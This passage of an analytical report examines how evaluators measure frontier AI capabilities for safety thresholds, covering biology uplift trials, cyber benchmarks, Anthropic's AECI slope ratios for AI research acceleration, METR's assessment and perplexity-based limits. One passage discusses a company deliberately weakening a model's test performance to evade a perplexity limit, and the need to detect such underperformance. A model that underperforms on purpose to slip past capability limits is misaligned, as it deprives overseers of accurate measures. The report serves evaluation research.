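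The model scored more than twice the expert average on the questions, yet the people it assisted made more than twice as many critical errors as the card's mark allows. These results are compatible because a test-taker gets credit for each question separately, while a protocol has to be right throughout. A protocol with 4.3 failures passes 76% of the 18 checks. If failures were independent and equally likely on every check, a writer with that pass rate would produce a protocol without critical errors less than 1% of the time (0.76¹⁸). Even at the card's mark of 1.8 failures, only about 15% of protocols would be free of them.

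The trial is also imprecise. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one day less. Each group had ten or twelve people and conditions differed between groups, so Anthropic could not rank models reliably enough to validate a test of their abilities.

Other results in the card were also mixed. On two longer automated virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which Anthropic considers a meaningful sign of capability at the lower biology threshold, and nobody gave a 4. Several experts found that the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

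In June 2026 the tests and the human exercises diverged in the opposite direction. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the virology questions, almost the same as Mythos Preview, and 0.77 and 0.91 on the two longer tasks, slightly below Mythos Preview. The new model wrote shorter answers that often left out small steps the rubric rewards, and Anthropic did not consider the drop a real loss of ability.

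The exercises with people suggested that the model was more capable. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign that the model might be nearing the upper biology threshold.

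Six teams are too few to establish much. If the two kinds of team were equally good, the generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so we can't tell from this exercise how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. In a separate trial, five three-person teams drew up catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

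Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the upper threshold but was close to it. A developer that tracked only the virology score would have seen no change from the previous model. In an outside review of Anthropic's later judgment on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR also notes that the company depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

### From the screen to the laboratory

Two studies of mid-2025 models allow a closer comparison between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so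 the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks modeled on a virology workflow, without technical instruction from staff. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

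Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of those with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

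The top of that interval is just below the bottom of the computer study's interval. The two ratios measure different outcomes in different people, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. But both studies used largely the same generation of models, and a developer who had assumed the first ratio would carry over to the laboratory would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices.

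The laboratory trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the group with models.

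Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognize wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later studied the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and report that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026.

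The cause affects what a developer should expect from the next model. A more knowledgeable model would change little if the main obstacle was the novices' inexperience, but if it was bad advice, uplift could rise quickly once a model could meet the demands of the steps where earlier models failed. An ability profile might detect that improvement if it measured the right abilities. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak protection in any case, because the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

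Evaluators can also build tests that are closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that existing benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The new tasks look more relevant to laboratory help than multiple-choice questions do, but only a trial could show whether they better predict how much a model helps in the laboratory.

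Even a good measure of uplift does not directly measure harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Evaluators can test hacking ability on a computer with tasks close to the real one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval one to five months).

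Some commentators had argued that the two models were about equally good at hacking, and the index helped settle the dispute. Part of the confusion came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and part from older benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated. Epoch separated the models by adding newer, harder benchmarks to the same scale. The direction of the jump is fairly certain, but its size is not, because the interval is wide.

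Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's tests on real software are consistent with the index for this skill. Earlier models could rarely exploit a flaw to run any code they chose on the target, but Mythos Preview often could.

An attacker also has to find a flaw first, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at organizations using Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

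That increase could reflect more searching as well as better searching. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. A 262% rise means 3.6 times as many flaws, so if organizations had spent five times as much on the search, they would have found about 28% fewer flaws per dollar. Epoch AI reports that the startup AISLE got some small open models to recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

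User reports also varied. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. But curl is a single library with few flaws left to find, so this result doesn't negate the more favorable ones. Epoch concluded that the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws matter, and that it was uncertain whether the model found more flaws on a fixed budget.

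A developer could not conclude from this evidence that "seven months ahead" described hacking ability as a whole. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws would have made the missing measurement obvious, which is a practical reason to report a profile. Neither score would measure the hazard directly, because the hazard also depends on who has access to the model and how quickly defenders repair their software.

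### What a profile would have to predict

Almost any score that rises over time will correlate with hazard. A profile should therefore inform threshold decisions only if it predicts in advance how much a particular model will help with particular tasks, and does so better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as the model's release date, its general score, or a single hazard benchmark. Expert forecasts are also a useful comparison. For the laboratory trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted completion rates of 27% with language models and 12% without, far above the actual results.

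The clearest test would compare two models with equal general scores but different strengths. In a hypothetical example, model X is better at interpreting images and model Y at calculation. Novices use each model for one task that depends on images and another that depends on calculation. The table shows the success rates that researchers might predict and observe.

| Model and task | Predicted from the general score | Predicted from the profile | Observed |
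|---|---|---|---|
| X, images | 45% | 55% | 52% |
| X, calculation | 45% | 35% | 38% |
| Y, images | 45% | 35% | 37% |
| Y, calculation | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Here the typical error (the root mean square) is 6.8 percentage points for the general score and 3.4 for the profile. If all four observed rates had been close to 45%, the profile would have added nothing, and a developer could have used the general score instead.

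A profile could rank the models correctly and still underestimate their success rates. If it predicted 10% where the trial found 30%, a developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a model was safe. Researchers should therefore report underestimates separately from overestimates, so that the two don't cancel in an average.

### A study that would test it

In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organizers proposes running such trials about twice a year to validate the quicker benchmarks that developers use for each new model. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. But most of the cost is fixed and adding another AI model for participants to use is straightforward, so comparing several models is more realistic than the total cost suggests.

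In a validation study, researchers would measure each model's profile, rate the demands of the trial's tasks, and publish a predicted success rate for every pairing of model and task, along with the competing predictions. They would then randomly assign participants to one of the models or to the internet alone, and graders who didn't know the assignments would score each step. Fixing the profiles and predictions beforehand would prevent the researchers from choosing whichever abilities fit the results.

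The number of people a study needs depends on the outcome it measures. An 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 435 people per group, or roughly 3,000 for six models and a control group. Detecting an increase from 40% to 60% on an intermediate step requires about 97 per group, or 680 in total. Testing predictions about intermediate steps would therefore require far fewer people, and it would also show at which steps a profile's predictions are wrong.

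Testing more models also makes a lucky result less likely. A profile with no predictive value would rank three models correctly by chance one time in six, but six models only one time in 720. Successive models from one developer would be a poor choice, because release dates alone might rank them correctly. Researchers should look for models with similar general scores but uneven abilities, and include at least one newer than any used to develop the prediction method.

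A profile that passed this test with novices might still fail with experts. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work from a model takes substantial expertise in both the science and using language models. The upper biology threshold concerns well-resourced teams, and METR notes that trials with such teams would be harder to staff and score. METR also warns that trials may underestimate real-world capability, because participants can be slow to learn how to use a model and outsiders may take months to build better tools around it. If so, a profile calibrated on the trial would underestimate it too.

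Cybersecurity would be an easier place to start. Researchers could give several models the same software and budget, score their ability to find flaws separately from their ability to exploit them, and repeat the test many times before recruiting anyone. This would also address the question about fixed budgets that Epoch could not answer.

Twice-yearly trials suit models whose developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if a later trial shows that the profile missed something, so the validation has to happen before publication.

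## What happened when a latent-ability index was used for an AI research threshold?

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The model had already saturated many of Anthropic's scored tests. Part of the remaining evidence was an estimate of the model's latent ability from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic described crossing the threshold as "compressing two years of progress into one". An index that tracks general ability over time seems well suited to this question, because its slope measures the pace of progress.

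Anthropic also had reason to want stronger evidence than staff opinion. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate, although it agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could automate all of it, and asked for more leading indicators. The AECI measures the speed of progress, but with a delay, as the April judgment showed.

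### The bend in the April trend

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combined them with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values.

Anthropic plotted its models' scores over time and chose an earlier model as a breakpoint. It fitted one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

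The result depended heavily on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the system card, gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one breakpoint, a ratio of 1.86, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another, a ratio of 4.3. The earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference between the ratios comes from the recent slopes.

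A single large jump can produce this pattern. In an invented example, a developer's models gain 15.5 points a year until one model scores 8 points above the trend. The table shows the ratio an analyst would get by drawing the later line over periods of different lengths, all ending with that model.

| Length of the later period | Growth in the later period, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
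| 12 months | 23.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 31.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 months | 63.5 | 4.1 |

The jump is the same size in every row. An analyst would need scores from later models to tell whether the developer had made one lucky advance or had permanently sped up.

The newest point has the most influence on the later slope, but it was also the least certain because, as Anthropic conceded, few of its benchmarks reached Mythos Preview's level. Outside estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the model on the existing trend of the public ECI, while Anthropic's index showed a jump. The two indices use different benchmarks, so each result could be accurate for its own set.

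### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

Even the lowest ratio, 1.86, was close to a doubling. But the threshold concerned progress that AI had accelerated, and in a passage of the card that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. The staff survey and the card's examples of the model's shortcomings supported the same conclusion.

The timing also limits what the model could have contributed to its own development. Anthropic made a first version available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the card. Most of the research that produced the model must have been finished by then, so any help from AI came mainly from earlier, weaker models. If Mythos Preview was speeding up research, the effect would appear in its successors' scores. A slope ratio therefore cannot show how much the newest model accelerates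 research, which is what a developer most needs to know before using that model widely.

Anthropic's explanation may well have been correct, since the company knows which ideas went into its model and who had them. But outsiders could not check it. The index also contributed little to the final answer, because the ratio only prompted the question of whether research had sped up, and Anthropic answered that question from private knowledge.

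### Are index points equal steps?

A slope ratio also assumes that a point gained at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point gained lower down. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after. The gains are 10 points and then 20, so the ratio is 2.0 and the pace of progress seems to have doubled. The table shows the same three scores on two other scales.

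| Scale | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Natural logarithm of the points | 0.095 | 0.167 | 1.75 |
| Points squared | 2,100 | 4,800 | 2.3 |

All three scales rank the models identically, but if the threshold is a doubling, the company has reached it on one scale, missed it on another and passed it on the third. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same number would not change the ratio, so the ECI's two arbitrarily fixed points do not affect it. Nonlinear rescaling does change the ratio.

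Item response theory offers one possible scale. Under the formula behind the index, each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so the steps are equal in that sense. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, for example, ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2, whether the model started at 120 or at 150. But this assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped (logistic) curve, differing only in position and steepness. If analysts replaced the logistic curve with another that fitted about as well, the order of the models would barely change, but the distances between them could.

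Benchmark designers can also distort the distances, because they aim new tests at current models. A change in the kind of test they build can then look like a change in the pace of AI progress. The formula can correct for this only if its assumption about the curves holds.

Even if AECI points were equal steps in the odds of passing tests, they might not be equal steps in the quantity the threshold concerns. Anthropic's policy illustrates its threshold with growth in effective scale (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). To link the index to effective scale, the company could train a series of models by one fixed method, increasing the computing power each time. If a tenfold increase raised the AECI by 10 points both in the range of older models and in the range of recent ones, the company would have good grounds for treating points as equal steps, at least for this purpose.

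If a tenfold increase added 10 points in the older range but only 7 in the recent one, the older growth of 15.5 points a year would equal 1.55 tenfold increases a year. The recent growth, 1.9 times as fast at about 29.5 points a year, would equal 4.2. The corrected ratio would be 2.7, and a developer that reported 1.9 would have seriously understated the acceleration.

Human working time could be another anchor, since ECI scores track METR's time horizons closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used this kind of relationship to convert Mythos Preview's jump into about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. METR's own interval for an early version of the model had an upper bound of 55 hours. METR's tasks measure poorly in that range, but the gap shows that it is unsafe to extend a relationship beyond the models used to establish it.

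A developer that lacks a good anchor can calculate the ratio on several plausible scales. If the ratio is well below 2 on all of them, or well above 2 on all of them, the choice of scale doesn't matter. Anthropic's ratios have mostly been close enough to 2 that the choice matters a great deal.

### From April to the August risk report

Later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* said that Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model than Mythos Preview, continued the earlier straight line. The reader suggested that a developer gets a one-time gain when it first trains a larger class of model. On that view, the April bend came from Anthropic building a larger model, and the company's pace of progress had not changed.

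Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic judged in its August Risk Report that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that the company had become less confident in this judgment as its task-based tests saturated. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems.

The same report contains a good example of what a single index can miss. It covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares its results with those of the company's strongest released model at the time, Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the gap was much larger:

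| Model | Score on the research-substitution test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic intended Model 2 for internal work and so did not give it the general skills that raise a model's AECI score. If so, a developer watching only that score would have underestimated the model most relevant to the threshold. One test does not prove that Model 2 has a different ability profile, and the scores are close enough that noise could explain part of the gap. But separate scores for research ability and general ability would be useful in cases like this.

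The private version of the report was more equivocal than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was accelerating research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 and was judged more likely to be too high than too low, but exceeding 2 overall still seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have any scientific meaning, yet the public wording used that difference to give a reassuring answer.

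### METR's assessment in November

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its review of the August report's section on automated research, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined how much Anthropic's AI R&D had sped up and why.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI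 companies give it access and free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny gives the AECI estimate behind this conclusion as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from that interval, which takes the AECI scale as given, puts the chance that the ratio is 2 or more at about 40%.

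Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks produced ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. These explanations have opposite implications for how far to trust the 1.9, and the index can't show which is correct.

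METR had a large advantage over Anthropic's April analysis because it had six more months of models to study, including unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the data from public models alone were compatible with a single step up at Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterward. That explanation no longer fit once METR added the internal models. Mowshowitz also reports earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, which were about 1.7 in the card for a Claude Haiku model and at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

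A mixture of the two explanations still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. The user also noticed that two of the internal models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Each internal model may be a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, in which case METR's graph contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

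The table brings the main estimates together.

| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, lowest | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, April, highest | 4.3 |
| METR, November, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, slope after allowing for a jump | 1.63 |

Every figure is above 1, which is good evidence of some acceleration on these benchmarks but much weaker evidence of a doubling. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated and that the link between scores on well-specified tasks and wider ability was uncertain. METR's own capability update later that month showed the same difficulty in measuring the newest models.

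METR based its conclusion on other evidence as well as the index. Most of the evidence it found most informative is missing from the published text, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that it had agreed to redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence affected. It also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

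The AECI therefore became the main public support for a conclusion based largely on other evidence. Readers can't examine that other evidence if they doubt the index. Those who find the index convincing may give it more weight than METR did.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

An analyst cannot tell from a trend in scores alone what caused it. A developer's models might improve faster because the developer bought more computing power, hired more people, found a better training method, or used AI to do the research. The analyst also has to measure the inputs other than AI and work out how much of the change they don't explain.

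METR did part of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind this estimate is in the redacted evidence.

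The 80% figure matters for the threshold because it is used to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed this year without AI. If growth rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI supplied 80% of the additional 0.9, then growth without AI would have been about 1.18. Progress would be 1.9 times as fast as in the past, but only about 1.6 times (1.9/1.18) as fast as it would have been this year without AI. The policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, so the second could determine whether the threshold is met.

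Faster growth in the index could also come from a new training method rather than from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on the public ECI had already risen by 90% in April 2024. That increase roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several trend shapes, including separate lines for reasoning and other models, and found acceleration in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The index's growth rate has therefore nearly doubled before, when AI systems were too weak to do much research.

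The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic went through this change later. The 2024 increase was mainly in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed none until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, rather than the industry's leading edge doubling its pace twice to reach four times its original rate. This explanation fits METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers, and METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the ways its estimate might be wrong.

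More data would not easily separate the two explanations. A new training method should make progress faster but keep its pace steady. AI that keeps getting better at research might be expected to keep increasing the pace, but good ideas also become harder to find, and the two effects could cancel out and also produce a straight line. METR's claim that AI is causing most of the present acceleration is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. Outsiders can't judge whether training methods are still responsible.

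Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, approaches the problem from the other direction, calculating in three steps how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each triple effective scale in a normal year, so it grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.

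Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI does not supply more of that. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at about a tenfold increase in researchers' effective speed, with wide uncertainty.

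Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close. The agreement shows that the claim about AI is not absurd, but the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't establish the cause. Self-reports are also a poor check. METR had criticized Anthropic's February survey partly because its own earlier research had found that people are bad at estimating such effects.

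A controlled experiment would give better evidence. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with its newest model and teams limited to an older one, then compare the resulting improvements in training efficiency. Even a small trial would directly measure the newest model's contribution, which no slope ratio can do, without waiting for later models. The experiment would be expensive, however, and a few months of projects might not represent the research that matters most.

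### Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic's public position changed within days of METR's assessment. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in its stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and judged that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

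This was a sensible use of a policy that allows either observation or expectation. A slope ratio measures models that already exist, so a developer that waited for a clear doubling would probably find out months after it had happened. But no value of the AECI ever triggered the threshold. The ratio was at least 1.86 in April, when Anthropic found the threshold uncrossed, and about 1.9 in November, when it declared the threshold met. Between those dates, the company had changed its view of the cause and of what would come next.

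### Perplexity as an alternative measure

OpenAI soon proposed a different measure for a related purpose. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

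A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

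Perplexity avoids some of the AECI's problems. It requires no estimates of benchmark difficulty, and adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's score. An evaluator can calculate it quickly from a large amount of text, so the sampling error is tiny. It is also better suited to a fixed limit than to a claim about speed, because an evaluator can tell whether a model has passed a limit even if the steps on the scale are unequal. But any claim that progress has doubled depends on the scale used. If perplexity falls from 4.0 to 3.6 and then to 3.0, the second improvement is 1.5 times the first in perplexity and 1.7 times in its logarithm.

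Someone would still have to decide where to set the limits, which requires knowing how a drop in perplexity relates to what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan released the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are routine and 10 contain the solution to a hard problem. One model raises the probability it gives the routine tokens from 95% to 99%. Another improves only on the 10 difficult tokens, from 1% to 50%. The average of −log p falls by about 0.04 in both cases, so perplexity improves almost equally, but only the second model has become much better at solving the problem.

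Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game. A company could weaken a model's predictions on the kind of text used for the test while leaving its other abilities intact. An agreed limit would need secret test texts and some way to detect deliberate underperformance, much as a dangerous-capability test does. A company could game the AECI in the same way, but it would have to lower its model's scores on many different benchmarks.

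His remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A model could then become much more capable without moving any closer to the limit. The AECI would register those gains if its benchmarks were hard enough to measure them.

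## Why have frontier evaluators seldom used these methods, and which now do?

Anthropic's use of the AECI is the clearest public example of a developer considering a latent-ability estimate when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Several other organizations have published related methods, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used them this way.

| Organization | Relevant method | Public use in a threshold decision |
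|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single index (AECI) | Part of the evidence on automated AI research |
| OpenAI | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Single index (researchers there co-wrote the ECI paper) | Unclear |
| METR | Difficulty curve (time horizon) and an index (MCI) | Evidence in outside reviews of developers' judgments |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hierarchical statistics (HiBayES); staff co-wrote an IRT study | None found |
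| Epoch AI | Single index (ECI) | Indirect, as the model for the AECI |
| Irregular | Difficulty curves | None found |

None of the seven appears to have based a threshold decision on a multi-dimensional profile or a task-level assessor. A non-exhaustive search of recent system cards found no profiles like those ADeLe produces, though developers may use them internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company adapted its safeguards to each model's "capability profile", but this seems to mean the thresholds each model had reached, not a set of measured abilities. Google DeepMind's entry is the least certain, because a research paper doesn't show how the company judges its own models.

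The index has a modest role even at Anthropic. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the AECI takes up about two of the ten pages on autonomy. The rest cover the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of research acceleration, and external testing. Epoch AI calls its work on the ECI "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together. It also says that its method for detecting acceleration looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual. Anthropic's slope ratio has the same limitation.

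### What outside reviewers have relied on

METR's reviews of three Claude models show how evaluators reach a judgment when their tests no longer give a clear answer. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks did not provide one, and METR said it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use. It still judged, from the test results, background trends and a little information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

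METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was one research task, a budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, along with another questionnaire and interview.

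Scores on 212 benchmarks are a good basis for an index. But with an index, METR would still have lacked hard tasks in June and depended on Anthropic for the scores.

### Irregular's capability levels

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the AI security company Irregular describes a method that a developer could apply to a threshold with little extra statistical work. Evaluators start with tasks sorted into levels of difficulty, run each task several times, and plot the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a value chosen in advance, such as 10%.

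Suppose a model succeeds in 98%, 85%, 45%, 14% and 2% of attempts at levels 1 to 5. If the evaluator joins these points with straight lines, the curve crosses 50% at about level 2.9 and 10% at about level 4.3. METR's headline time horizon uses the 50% rate, and ADeLe's ability scores roughly do too. The 10% rate suits threshold judgments better, because an attacker can keep trying.

A low success rate takes more testing to measure. An evaluator who sees two successes in 20 attempts can say only that the true rate is probably between 1% and 32%. In the example, that range covers both level 4 and level 5.

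Irregular keeps this measurement separate from threat modeling, which determines what level would be dangerous. An attacker can usually carry out a threat with any of several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum levels. A model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums for any one combination. For example, one route into a company's network might require level 4 in exploiting software flaws, while another might require only level 2 in exploitation and level 2 in moving between machines. A model at level 3 in exploitation and level 2 in movement meets only the second route's requirements.

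This is a small ability profile in which strength in one skill can't make up for a missing one. It also requires a developer to list the routes it has considered, so critics can point out any it missed. The result depends on whether the task designers put each task at the right level, which is the problem ADeLe's rubrics try to solve.

### The UK institute's hierarchical tools

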